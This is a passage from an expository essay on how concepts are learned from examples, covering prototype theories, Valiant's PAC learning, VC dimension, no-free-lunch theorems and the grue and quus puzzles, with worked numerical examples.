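Multiplication also lets a single difference outweigh many similarities. A mannequin looks like a human being in most ways, but nobody who knows what it is counts it as one. If the number for the difference between living and nonliving is close to 0, so is the whole product. Being alive then works much like a necessary condition, although the learner has only remembered cases and a tendency to pay attention to that difference.

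The recognition view needs an account of how a person could sort things reliably without applying a definition, and exemplar models provide a detailed one. The experiments used small sets of simple stimuli, so they are better evidence that people can sort this way than that they do so with games or furniture.

### Odd numbers

People find robins better examples of birds than penguins, but such differences in typicality do not show that a concept lacks a definition. They once seemed to, because it was hard to see why people would rank some birds above others if all birds met the same conditions for being a bird. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman, in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983), tested this on categories that clearly do have definitions. People rated 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, although both fully meet the definition of a whole number that two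 does not divide exactly. They also rated some even numbers above others, and took less time to confirm that the better examples belonged. Even people who said that a number is either odd or not gave graded ratings.

Typicality effects cannot show that a category has no definition. Rosch and Mervis did not quite claim that they could. They expected family resemblance to matter in all categories, including those with formal criteria for membership. Their evidence that furniture lacks a common feature comes from the lists of attributes, so it is not affected by the discovery of typicality effects in odd numbers, which do have a definition.

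A common response to the objection is to divide a concept into two parts, a prototype that allows quick recognition and a "core" that determines what really belongs. This is plausible for odd numbers, because someone who hesitates over 447 can check whether it is divisible by two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another case that seems to require a core. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, say that it is still a dog, so they are clearly not judging by its appearance.

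If the core has to be a definition, however, most of the old difficulties come back, because nobody has produced definitions for most concepts. The child who says the altered animal is still a dog probably cannot say what makes it one. Many psychologists think the child relies on a rough theory of animals in which something hidden inside a dog makes it a dog. This is a problem for theories that explain all sorting by visible similarity, but hardly for the claim that people can sort without a definition, since the child seems to be doing so.

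### Pet fish

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a different objection, based on how concepts combine. People who understand "pet" and "fish" can understand "pet fish", even if they have never heard the phrase. Definitions explain this easily, since a pet fish is whatever meets both definitions. Prototypes are harder to combine. A typical pet is furry and a typical fish is grey, but a typical pet fish is small and brightly coloured. A goldfish is therefore an excellent example of a pet fish, despite being a rather poor example of a pet and of a fish. Other combinations, such as "chairs that were purchased on a Wednesday", do not seem to have a prototype at all. Fodor argued that concepts cannot be prototypes, because concepts combine and prototypes don't.

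Psychologists and philosophers have offered several replies. One is that people know what pet fish look like because they have seen some. An exemplar model can use those memories without deriving "brightly coloured" from the words "pet" and "fish". This accounts for goldfish but not for the Wednesday chairs, which nobody remembers as a group.

Someone who can recognize a chair and read a receipt can identify the chairs bought on a particular date by picking out the chairs and then checking the dates, even though no prototype of such a chair exists. The same procedure may fail with pet fish. A person who recognized only typical pets and typical fish would reject a goldfish both as a pet and as a fish. To use the procedure, they must also be able to recognize unusual pets and unusual fish, which requires more than a good match to the most typical ones.

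The pet-fish objection is strongest against theories that say a concept is only a prototype. Someone can instead hold that prototypes explain quick sorting and that something else explains how concepts combine. They then have to say what that is, and a definition is one candidate.

### Definitions that anyone can write

Rosch and Mervis concede that an ingenious philosopher or psychologist can always invent attributes that define a category. A critic of Wittgenstein might define "game" by joining the features of games with "or". Wittgenstein calls this playing with words, but he has a more substantial answer. Such a definition covers the games its author has thought of. When somebody invents a game with a new combination of features, the definition may exclude it and need another clause, whereas people who know the word will often just call the new activity a game.

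A formula with precise terms also classifies items that people do not classify consistently. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students judged 540 item-category pairs in two sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. With intermediate items such as bookends, they disagreed with each other, and the same student often gave a different answer in the second session. A precise formula would have to either count bookends as furniture or exclude them. Wittgenstein says he could not accept a sharp boundary around "game" as the one he had always had in mind, because he had never had one in mind.

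But a definition can be vague too. "A person between childhood and adulthood" is a short, reasonable definition of "adolescent", and people will hesitate over whether a particular nineteen-year-old fits it, just as they hesitate over whether to call that person an adolescent. The students' changing answers are therefore evidence against a sharp definition of furniture, but there may still be a short, vague one that nobody has found yet.

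## What the theory of learning from examples proves

Prototype and exemplar models describe how people might sort things without a definition, but they do not explain how many examples a learner needs or why a way of sorting that worked on old cases should work on new ones. These questions have mathematical answers once we specify where the examples come from and how many mistakes the learner may make. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, specified both and proved that machines can learn whole classes of concepts in a practical number of steps.

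### Learning without being programmed

Valiant counts a program as learned if a machine acquired it "by any means other than explicit programming". A machine has learned a concept if it has learned a program that recognizes the concept's instances. He has in mind skills such as recognizing a table, which people learn but find hard to describe as a procedure. He excludes innate skills and those that consist of following memorized instructions.

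Valiant judges a learner by how well it sorts, which fits the view that recognition is enough. He also assumes that a program does the sorting, which that view does not require. In his proofs, these programs are logical formulas.

Valiant also had to decide how much a teacher may help. A teacher who could choose the examples and their order could use them as a code, with one object standing for a dot and another for a dash, and spell out the whole program, which would amount to programming the learner. But a learner with no examples might have to try an enormous number of combinations of features before it found a single instance. Valiant's compromise was to supply random examples, as they occur in nature. For some classes of concepts, the learner can also choose an object and be told whether it is an instance.

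### The terms of the guarantee

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes the slightly different version of the theory that researchers now mostly use. Servedio imagines a child looking at pictures of animals while an adult says which ones are dogs.

An *example* is an object together with the right answer, such as a picture of a spaniel and the word "yes". The objects come from a *distribution*, a fixed set of probabilities with which different objects turn up. These probabilities can be anything, and the learner does not know them. But the objects in the examples and the new objects used to test the learner must all be drawn independently from the same distribution. As Servedio remarks, an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah may find that knowledge useless in a rain forest.

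The *error* of a rule is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a new object from the distribution. If 2 per cent of the pictures show greyhounds, a rule that rejects every greyhound and makes no other mistakes has an error of 2 per cent.

The learner picks its rule from a *hypothesis class*, the set of rules it can consider. In the basic version of the theory, we assume that one rule in the class is perfect. The learner has to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error is at most ε, but this need not be the perfect rule. ε ("epsilon") is the largest error we will tolerate and δ ("delta") is the largest risk of failure, so 1 − δ is the *confidence*. "Probably" in the theory's name refers to δ and "approximately correct" to ε.

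The theory needs both allowances. The learner may never see a very rare kind of dog, so we cannot expect a perfect rule. It may also have bad luck with its examples. Granade's *PHYS771 Lecture 15*, notes on a lecture by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a baby who only ever hears "what a cute baby!" and so has no basis for judging whether any other sentence is grammatical.

A class is PAC learnable if some learner can meet this standard for every concept in the class, every distribution and every choice of ε and δ, with the number of examples fixed in advance. Valiant also required the learner to finish in a reasonable time, which rules out some classes that would otherwise qualify.

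### Striking out conditions

Near the end of his paper, Valiant describes a robot that has discovered how to recognize elephants. It can pass on this ability to other robots by calling out "elephant" whenever one appears, if its rule for recognizing them has a certain logical form. This follows from Theorem A, the paper's first result.

The simplest rules of the right form are conjunctions, lists of yes/no conditions that must all hold. Suppose the robots can detect whether an animal has a trunk, has four legs, is grey and has tusks. The first robot's rule is "has a trunk and has four legs", which the second robot has to learn. A rule can require or forbid each of these four features, so there are eight possible conditions. The second robot starts with all eight, which no animal could meet, since nothing both has and lacks a trunk. Whenever it hears "elephant", it removes every condition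 that the animal in front of it violates.

| Animal called "elephant" | Conditions struck out | Conditions left |
|---|---|---|
| Grey, with trunk, four legs and tusks | no trunk, not four legs, not grey, no tusks | trunk, four legs, grey, tusks |
| Grey, with trunk and four legs, no tusks | tusks | trunk, four legs, grey |
| Grey, with trunk, four legs and tusks | none | trunk, four legs, grey |
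| Red with dust, with trunk, four legs and tusks | grey | trunk, four legs |

After the fourth elephant, the second robot has the right rule. Until then, it would have rejected a dusty red elephant. If red elephants are rare, the robot may take a long time to drop "grey" from its rule, but it will also seldom make this mistake.

The robot can miss elephants in this way, but it never accepts an animal that isn't one. Every elephant has a trunk and four legs, so no elephant can make the robot strike out either condition. Its rule therefore always contains both true conditions, perhaps with some unnecessary ones, and any animal that meets the whole list is an elephant. People who retell this informally sometimes reverse it and say the learner may give false positives but never false negatives. In fact, the learner starts with every condition, so its rule is too strict at first and becomes less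 strict with each correction.

This guarantee depends on the class containing a perfect rule. If a museum puts up a life-size model with a trunk and four legs, the robot will call it an elephant. In that case, "has a trunk and has four legs" is not a perfect rule, and no other rule about these four features could tell the model from a live elephant. Valiant notes that learners for other classes may need to make errors in both directions, and the modern definition counts both kinds of error.

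The robot needs surprisingly few elephants because it can make only a limited number of corrections. Whenever it wrongly rejects an elephant, it strikes out every condition that elephant violates, which is always at least one. With 20 features, it starts with 40 conditions and the first elephant removes 20 of them, so it can make at most 20 more corrections. Suppose its rule still misses more than 5 per cent of elephants. Each new elephant then has more than a 5 per cent chance of prompting a correction, so the robot should make at least one correction every 20 elephants on average. After several hundred elephants, the rule has probably either become good enough or lost all its conditions, in which case it accepts every elephant. Valiant's proof calculates how many extra elephants to allow for bad luck.

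### Concepts whose members share no feature

Theorem A also covers rules whose conditions can list alternatives, such as "has tusks or is female", as long as the number of alternatives in each condition has a fixed limit. The learner starts with every possible condition within that limit and strikes conditions out as before. Computer scientists call this form of rule *k-conjunctive normal form*, where *k* is the limit.

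With a limit of two, the rules include some family-resemblance concepts. One is the category of cards used earlier to illustrate Medin and Schaffer's theory, whose members are a small red circle, a large red triangle and a large blue circle. Valiant's learner starts with conditions such as "large", "large or blue" and "red or round". The small red circle violates the first two, so the learner removes them. After it has processed all three members, exactly three conditions remain: "large or red", "large or round" and "red or round". A card meets all three if and only if it has at least two of the features large, red and round.

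So the learner accepts a large red circle that it has never seen, as people probably would according to Medin and Schaffer's theory. But the learner has found a short definition of the category, even though no feature is common to all its members. It has no prototype and no memory of individual cards.

### How many examples are enough

Many other learners have a similar guarantee. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) proves one for any learner that chooses, from a finite hypothesis class, a rule that fits all its examples.

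Zhang and Wang's notes on Valiant's Harvard course, *CS 228* (2020), compare each rule to a coin. For every example we toss all the coins, and a coin lands heads if its rule gives the right answer. We throw away any coin that lands tails. The coin for the perfect rule always lands heads, so at least one coin remains. After many tosses, any others left probably land heads nearly every time.

To calculate how many examples we need, we call a rule bad if its error is more than ε. A bad rule gives the right answer on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it gives the right answer on all *m* of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).

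Let |H| be the number of rules in the class. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The chance that *any* bad rule survives is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm). We want this to be no more than δ. Taking natural logarithms and rearranging gives:

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With this many examples, every bad rule has probably failed at least once, so the learner can safely choose any rule that is left.

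Suppose the objects have 20 yes/no features and the rules are conjunctions. A conjunction can require a feature, forbid it or ignore it, so there are 3^20 rules, or about 3.5 billion. For an error of at most 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01. The natural logarithm of 3^20 is about 21.97 and that of 100 is about 4.61. Their sum divided by 0.05 is just under 532, so 532 examples are enough. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible objects, so the learner has seen at most about one in 2,000 of them.

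The number of rules has little effect on the number of examples needed, because only its logarithm appears in the formula. With 40 features there are about a trillion possible objects, but 971 examples are enough. Reducing the risk of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million also adds relatively few examples, raising the original 532 to 716. Greater accuracy requires many more, since reducing the error from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent multiplies the number of examples by ten.

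A rule with an error of 5 per cent is wrong about 5 per cent of the objects that turn up. It could be wrong about most of the million possible objects if the ones it gets wrong hardly ever turn up. Valiant accepted this because he thought a program's answers on unnatural inputs did not matter.

### Why the learner cannot consider every rule

A learner that considered every possible way of sorting the million objects, instead of only conjunctions, would have 2^1,048,576 rules to choose from. The formula then requires about 14.5 million examples, nearly 14 times the number of possible objects. A better proof would not help this learner, because for any object it has not seen, exactly half the rules that fit its examples accept the object and half reject it.

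A learner therefore needs an *inductive bias*, something that makes it prefer some rules to others that fit the examples equally well. One kind is a restricted hypothesis class, such as the second robot's restriction to conjunctions. The robot also has a second bias, because it chooses the strictest conjunction that fits. After its first two elephants, "has a trunk" would fit as well as "has a trunk, has four legs and is grey", but the robot keeps the longer list. The finite-class bound depends only on the restriction to conjunctions.

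Zhang and Wang report an example from Valiant's first lecture. Half of the whole numbers from 1 to 10^100 are "positive" and the rest are "negative". A learner sees 300 of them with their labels and has to classify others. This is impossible without assumptions. Valiant assumes that a program only 100 bits long classifies every number correctly, and that the training and test numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution. There are at most 2^100 programs of that length. One that is wrong more than a quarter of the time would fit all 300 examples with probability below 0.75^300, which is less than 2^−120. So the chance that any program this inaccurate fits all 300 examples is less than one in a million.

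If a concept has a short, precise definition, even one that nobody knows, that is a reason to expect that examples contain enough information to learn it. Suppose the definition is no longer than 200 characters, in a language with 30 characters including the space. There are at most 30^200 definitions within that length, so by the finite-class bound, 13,697 examples are enough for an error of 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The learner just has to find *any* definition within that length that fits the examples. The bound doesn't cover computing time, and finding such a definition might take longer than the age of the universe.

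But the bound depends on the number of rules, not on how simple they are. A learner choosing among a hundred very complicated rules would need only 185 examples to reach the same standard. People usually keep the class of rules small by considering only simple ones, since there aren't many short formulas. In Granade's notes, Aaronson argues that anyone who learns from experience ignores almost all conceivable hypotheses, and that this works because the universe is reasonably simple. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the right rule is in the class. In Aaronson's example of a baby learning to speak, the class consists of the languages the baby can consider before hearing any of them, and the proof takes that class as given.

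### Infinitely many rules

The finite-class bound is useless for an infinite class, because the logarithm of |H| is infinite. Many ordinary concepts depend on measurements that can take infinitely many values. Blumer and colleagues give the example of a man of "medium build", whom they define as weighing between 150 and 185 pounds and standing between 5 feet 4 inches and 6 feet tall. On a chart of height against weight, men of medium build fill a rectangle. The learner knows only that the concept is some rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides.

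A simple learner draws the smallest such rectangle that contains all the men described to it as medium. Like the robot, it never gives a false positive, because its rectangle lies inside the true one. It misclassifies only men who fall in the gap between the two.

The proof uses four strips, one along each inside edge of the true rectangle, each just wide enough to contain 1.25 per cent of all men. If the learner has seen at least one man from each strip, its rectangle reaches into all four, and the gap between the two rectangles contains at most 5 per cent of men. The chance that *m* random men all miss a particular strip is 0.9875^m, so the chance that they all miss at least one of the four is at most 4 × 0.9875^m, which is below 1 per cent for 480 men.

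The learner needs only 480 examples to choose from infinitely many rectangles because rectangles are limited in how they can divide a group of men. The *VC dimension*, named after the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this limit. A class *shatters* a set of objects if, for every way of labelling the objects yes or no, some rule in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

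Suppose we have four men, one light, one heavy, one short and one tall, who are otherwise average. For each of the 16 ways to choose some, all or none of them, we can draw a rectangle that contains the chosen men and leaves out the others, so rectangles shatter this set. They cannot shatter any set of five. If we pick the lightest, heaviest, shortest and tallest of any five men, at least one man is left over, and his weight and height lie within the range of the men we picked. A rectangle that contains those men must also contain him, so no rectangle gives them "yes" and him "no". The VC dimension of rectangles is therefore 4.

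The textbook chapter *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* stresses that a class can have dimension 4 without shattering every set of four. Rectangles cannot shatter a set of four men with the same height and different weights, because any rectangle that contains the lightest and the heaviest also contains the two in between. The dimension of rectangles is still at least 4, because they can shatter at least one other set of four.

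The same chapter proves that a class of dimension 4 can label 100 objects in at most 4,087,976 of the 2^100 conceivable ways, a number with 31 digits. An infinite class of low dimension therefore behaves much like a finite one on any particular group of examples. Blumer and colleagues use this to prove that a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The number of examples a learner needs is roughly proportional to the dimension. Their general formula gives 5,135 examples for rectangles at the same error and confidence. This is over ten times as many as the argument about strips requires, but the formula applies to every class of dimension 4 and to any learner that chooses a rule from the class that fits the examples.

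A class of infinite dimension is not learnable. To see why, suppose that a class shatters a set of 1,000 objects and that every example is drawn from this set, with each object equally likely. A learner that has seen 500 of the objects has no information about the labels of the rest, because the class contains a rule for every possible labelling. If we choose the true rule by tossing a coin for each object, the learner will be wrong about half of the unseen objects on average, and so about a quarter of the whole set. A class of infinite dimension shatters sets of any size, so for any fixed number of examples we can choose a set large enough to keep the error this high.

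Rules that list any number of separate age ranges, such as "under 5, or 12 to 15, or over 65", form a class of this kind. With a long enough list, a rule can fit any labels given to a group of people who all differ in age. The class is unlearnable in the sense that no single number of examples is enough for all its rules. But Blumer and colleagues show that a fairly small sample is enough to learn a rule with only a few ranges.

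The theorem also requires the class to be "well-behaved", so that the probabilities in the proof make sense. Blumer and colleagues describe this technical condition as relatively benign. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) proves that some such condition is necessary by constructing a strange class of dimension 1 and a learner that always fits its examples but does not meet the PAC standard. This cannot happen when the number of possible objects is finite.

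### When no rule fits perfectly

The assumption that the class contains a perfect rule is often unrealistic. The first robot might sometimes call out "elephant" by mistake, or the concept might not be a conjunction of the features that the second robot can detect. People may also label the same thing differently on different days, like the students who changed their minds about whether bookends are furniture. If they call bookends furniture half the time, and 4 per cent of the items they see are bookends, every rule has an error of at least 2 per cent.

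*Agnostic learning* drops the assumption that some rule in the class makes no errors. The learner has to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error is at most ε more than that of the best rule in the class. With enough examples, it can do this by choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on them.

A learner usually needs many more examples when no rule is perfect, because it cannot discard a rule after a single mistake. It has to estimate how often each rule goes wrong, much as a pollster estimates support for a candidate, and halving the margin of error takes about four times as many people. The number of examples in the usual bounds therefore grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. For conjunctions of 20 features, the standard argument requires about 21,800 examples to come within 5 percentage points of the best rule's error rate, compared with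 532 when one of the rules is perfect.

Allowing for imperfect rules does not change which classes are learnable. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a class is learnable in the agnostic sense if and only if it has finite VC dimension, just as before. But *On computable learning of continuous features* (2021) notes that while every agnostic learner also succeeds when a perfect rule exists, some learners succeed only then. For example, if the second robot's teacher once shouts "elephant" at a rhinoceros, the robot strikes out "has a trunk" and can never put it back, so it may then accept any animal with four legs.

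The agnostic guarantee also limits a learner's error only relative to the best rule in the class. If that rule is wrong 30 per cent of the time, a learner that is wrong 35 per cent of the time can meet the standard.

### The formula that the learner produces

Theorem A proves that a learner can acquire some concepts without being told their definitions. It does not prove that these concepts have no definition, or that the learner could not state one. The second robot, for example, ends up with "has a trunk and has four legs", which it could print out. The proof also assumes that the concept has a formula of the right form, since otherwise no rule in the class would be perfect. Valiant concludes that a learnable concept is "nothing more than a short program" for telling some natural inputs from others. That conclusion is closer to the view that concepts have definitions than to Wittgenstein's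 view.

Even so, a person might not be able to take in the learner's whole formula. Suppose there are 20 features, each condition may offer up to three alternatives, and the true rule is "has a trunk". The learner keeps that condition, but it also keeps "has a trunk or is grey", "has a trunk or is not grey", "has a trunk or is grey or has tusks" and every other condition with "has a trunk" among its alternatives, because no elephant violates them. That makes 723 conditions in all. The redundant ones would be easy to remove in this case, but Theorem A does not require the learner to remove them.

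Other learners need not produce a readable formula. The modern definition lets a learner use rules that differ in form from the concept it is learning, as long as it can apply them to any object in a reasonable time. Servedio observes that a learner's ability to predict accurately implicitly defines a rule. In this sense, a neural network's answers also define a rule, whether or not anyone could write it in readable form.

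Some learnable classes also contain concepts that nobody could define exactly in words. Most rectangles, for example, have no exact finite description, because there are more rectangles than finite strings of letters and digits. This implies little about everyday concepts, because rounding the positions of a rectangle's edges to enough digits gives a definition that is wrong as rarely as we like.

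Valiant also considers teachers who cannot explain their own judgments. He proves that, for certain formulas made by joining conjunctions with "or", a learner can succeed if it sees random instances and can also ask about cases of its own choosing. The teacher need not understand how they reach their answers for the learner to end up with an explicit formula that approximates their judgments. Justice Stewart could have taught such a learner by classifying films and answering its questions about imaginary ones. If his verdicts followed a formula of this kind, which the theorem does not establish, the learner could have written down an approximate version of the test he doubted he could ever state.

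The learner would also have to recognize the features that the formula mentions, just as the robots must recognize trunks. Valiant allows these features to be basic inputs, programmed concepts, or concepts the learner acquired earlier. His theorem explains how a learner that recognizes trunks and legs can learn to recognize elephants, but the features it starts with need a different explanation.

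If red elephants are rare enough, the second robot may finish learning with the rule "has a trunk, has four legs and is grey". This short, explicit formula gives the right answer about nearly every animal the robot will meet, but it differs from the first robot's rule. The second robot cannot discover the difference from the elephants it has seen, because they were all grey.

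## The view that examples never fix a concept

The second robot could not tell from its grey elephants whether an elephant has to be grey. Sceptics about learning from examples think that every learner is in the robot's position. However many examples a learner has seen, more than one rule fits them all, and these rules give different answers about some case it has not seen. Hardly anyone disputes this logical point, but people disagree about what follows from it. Their conclusions range from the modest claim that examples are useless without some further assumption to the radical claim that there is no fact about which concept a person has learned.

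### No free lunch

In the 1990s, the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the first "no-free-lunch" theorems about learning. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates these theorems with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tried six kinds, disliked them all, and wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. Each of the two could be tasty or not, so there are four possibilities. Whatever the person predicts, one possibility makes both predictions right, one makes both wrong, and two make exactly one right. If the four possibilities count equally, the average error is one half.

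The same is true of any finite set of objects and any sample that leaves some of them out. If every possible way of labelling the objects yes or no counts equally, any learner will be wrong, on average, about exactly half of the objects outside the sample. This includes a learner that ignores its examples and one that predicts the opposite of every pattern it finds. Wolpert and Schaffer reached the same result for labels that depend partly on chance.

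This doesn't contradict Valiant's guarantees. Conjunctions are a tiny fraction of all the ways to label the objects, and a learner that does well on them offsets this by doing slightly worse than guessing on the rest. The finite-class bound showed that, with 20 features, a learner that treated every labelling as possible would need more examples than there are objects.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Engineers often choose between rules by holding back some examples and picking the rule that predicts them best. On Wolpert's view, nobody can show without further assumptions that this works better than picking the rule that predicts them worst. His *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) extends the point to people. If two scientists each use a fixed procedure to get from data to a hypothesis, we have no a priori reason to prefer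 one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

The weak point of this argument is that it counts every labelling equally. If every labelling is equally likely, the seventh bowl has a fifty-fifty chance of being tasty whatever the first six were like, so the calculation assumes from the start that nothing can be learned from experience. Wolpert replied that anyone who thinks the real world suits their algorithm better than this must show that it does. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must first justify his own assumption, and that he has given no good reason to assign probabilities to possible worlds at all.

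They think a weaker result still holds. Any learner that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. In one textbook version, the learner sees at most half of the possible objects, and its expected error is at least a quarter on some labelling, although another learner would make no errors on that labelling.

According to *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a survey of the field, learning is possible only if we exclude "artificial cases". That requires a way to tell which cases are artificial.

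### Grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue" in the 1950s to show what is wrong with simplicity, the obvious test for choosing between hypotheses. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses a version in which "grue" means green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" means blue before that date and green afterwards. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses make different predictions about 2030.

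Goodman pointed out that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the language we start with. Most people reply that "grue" is more complicated because its definition mentions a date. But people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards", so they would find our hypothesis more complicated.

Aaronson's version of the hypothesis requires emeralds to change colour, but Goodman's original does not. In Goodman's version, a thing is grue if someone examines it before the date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. "All emeralds are grue" then means that the emeralds in our sample are green and the rest are blue. We could invent a similar hypothesis about any sample.

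Goodman's own solution was that people are right to project "green" into the future because they have often done so before, whereas nobody has done so with "grue". This describes our practice well. But it makes the right prediction depend on the history of a language, and a sceptic can ask why that history should have any bearing on the colour of emeralds.

### Quus

Goodman assumed that we know what "green" and "grue" mean and asked which to use for predictions. The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised a doubt about meaning itself in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

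Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that, to use "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5. Perhaps she has always meant "quus" by it. The quus of two numbers is their ordinary sum if both are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise. All her earlier answers fit both rules, so the sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant plus.

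She might say that she was following instructions, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. But she also learned "count" from a limited number of examples, and the sceptic can reinterpret that word too. Wittgenstein had described a pupil who learns to add 2 repeatedly and does it correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil insists that he is going on in the same way.

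She might also say that she would have answered 125 if anyone had asked her earlier. Kripke replies that people are disposed to make mistakes, and that some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. Her dispositions explain what she says but don't settle what she *ought* to say, given what she meant. Kripke concludes, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that no fact about her alone settles what she meant. We say that she means plus because her answers agree with ours often enough for us to trust her with sums. Many of Kripke's readers doubt that Wittgenstein held this view.

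Random examples would quickly rule out quus itself. If the woman had practised on random pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, about two-thirds of the pairs would have included a number of 57 or more, so five sums would have distinguished plus from quus with a probability of more than 99 per cent. But the sceptic can replace 57 with a number larger than any that people will ever add. In Valiant's theory, the difference between plus and this new rule is negligible, because a learner who picks the wrong one will practically never make a mistake. This is reasonable if we want a good calculator, but it doesn't answer Kripke's question. The PAC definition starts from a rule that determines the correct labels, and Kripke's sceptic asks what could make it true that the teacher has that rule in mind instead of a rival.

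### The reply from inductive bias

Learning theorists reply that no learner starts from examples alone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the no-free-lunch theorems are about procedures that take in only data, whereas many standard algorithms also need a hypothesis class, which the user supplies. Given that class, a user can have good reason to prefer one algorithm to another. In any class of finite VC dimension, choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples has the agnostic guarantee and choosing the one that makes the most does not, so not all algorithms are equally justified.

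It also concedes the sceptic's first point, since the examples do not determine a rule until somebody has chosen a class. A zoologist might tell a robot to consider trunks and legs because of what she already knows about animals. A follower of David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who asked what justifies learning from experience, will ask how she learned that. Sterkenburg and Grünwald deny that she needs a general principle that nature is favourable to learning, and say that each application can have its own local justification. This is a good account of how people defend a particular choice, but it will not satisfy a sceptic who wants a justification that relies on no earlier learning, because her knowledge of animals came from earlier learning with its own bias.

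Some computer scientists have hoped to justify Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, as a bias for every case. In 1987, Blumer and three colleagues proved that any "Occam algorithm" is a PAC learner. Such an algorithm always finds a fairly short rule that fits its examples. If the true rule takes ℓ bits to describe and there are *m* examples, the learner's rule can take at most ℓ^c × m^α bits, where *c* is at least 1 and α is less than 1. This limit grows more slowly than the number of examples, so with enough examples, there are too few candidate rules for a bad one to be likely to fit them all by luck.

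Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, argues that this does not support the razor at all. Like the finite-class bound, the proof depends on how many rules the learner considers, not on how simple they are. Herrmann proves a very similar theorem that, interpreted the same way, would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor" that prefers complex hypotheses.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that a learner's collection must also contain the true rule or something close to it. A learner that starts with short definitions and keeps raising the length limit will eventually reach any definition of finite length. It can't start with the most complicated definition and work down, because there may not be one. It also has no reason to expect the true rule to be in an arbitrary collection of long definitions unless it already knows something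 about that rule.

But they agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple rules are more likely to be true. They regard length as a convenient way to order rules. Trying the rules in any other sequence would also eventually reach the true one.

This brings back Goodman's problem, since a language with "grue" orders the rules differently. Aaronson argues that the difference matters less as learning problems become more complicated. Suppose speakers of the grue language need 60 extra characters to define "green", after which they can use the word freely. For a rule that takes us 200 characters, they must allow 260, which raises the finite-class bound from 13,697 examples to 17,779. For a rule of 20,000 characters, the extra 60 raise the bound by only about 0.3 per cent. Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", where *n* is the size of the problem.

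He does not claim to have solved the riddle. He thinks that "green" fits the structure of the world and "grue" goes against it, for reasons that have more to do with the world than with language. His calculation is also about the number of examples, and more examples would not help here, because every emerald examined before 2030 fits both hypotheses. The PAC guarantee covers only new emeralds from the same source as the old ones, so if that source yields only emeralds from before 2030, the guarantee does not extend to later ones. A learner who believes in grue would meet the PAC standard through the end of 2029, as would one who believes in green, but the theory does not guarantee either learner's predictions after that.

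We do have evidence about which biases have worked so far. According to Keinath-Esmail and Louis, deep neural networks have a strong built-in preference for functions with short descriptions. They learn simple functions of yes/no features well and do badly on the great majority, which are complex. Their average performance over all such functions is no better than chance, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires. Their success with photographs and language therefore suggests that the data people care about is unusually simple. Keinath-Esmail and Louis think the important question is why that data is so simple.

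### Natural and unnatural inputs

Valiant accepts that two people who have learned the same concept may differ about cases neither ever meets. He requires them to agree only on nearly all natural inputs, the ones that turn up in practice. He writes that as a concept passes from person to person, its meaning may vary substantially, and any remaining consensus will be meaningful only for natural inputs. He concludes from this that philosophical thought experiments about unnatural situations "may be meaningless activities".

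Wittgenstein would have had some sympathy for the view that examples never fix a concept. In *Philosophical Investigations* he imagines a chair that vanishes when someone goes to fetch it and later reappears. He asks whether we have rules for deciding if such a thing is a chair, and suggests that we can use the word without them.

Philosophers can reply that people often agree about cases they have never encountered, such as a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon. Valiant's theorems give no reason to expect this agreement, but they don't rule it out. People who share a bias as well as examples will probably extend a concept in the same way.

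One of Valiant's learners also relies on something close to a thought experiment. It takes a natural instance, sets aside one feature at a time, and queries the teacher on whether the thing would still be an instance whatever the value of that feature. For an elephant, a query might be "Would this be an elephant whether or not it was grey?" The proof requires correct answers to these queries even if every elephant in nature is grey. If such answers were meaningless, the learner could not use them to drop "grey" from its rule.

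Imaginary cases matter in science too. Aaronson thinks the most serious drawback of the basic theory is its assumption that the learner will meet only the kinds of cases it trained on. He thinks the theory describes a student who prepares for an exam with last year's questions, but not an Einstein who predicts phenomena unlike any observed before. A good physical theory implies what would happen even in a case as unnatural as the Sun suddenly disappearing. Aaronson says that finding a mathematical model of this kind of learning is an open problem.

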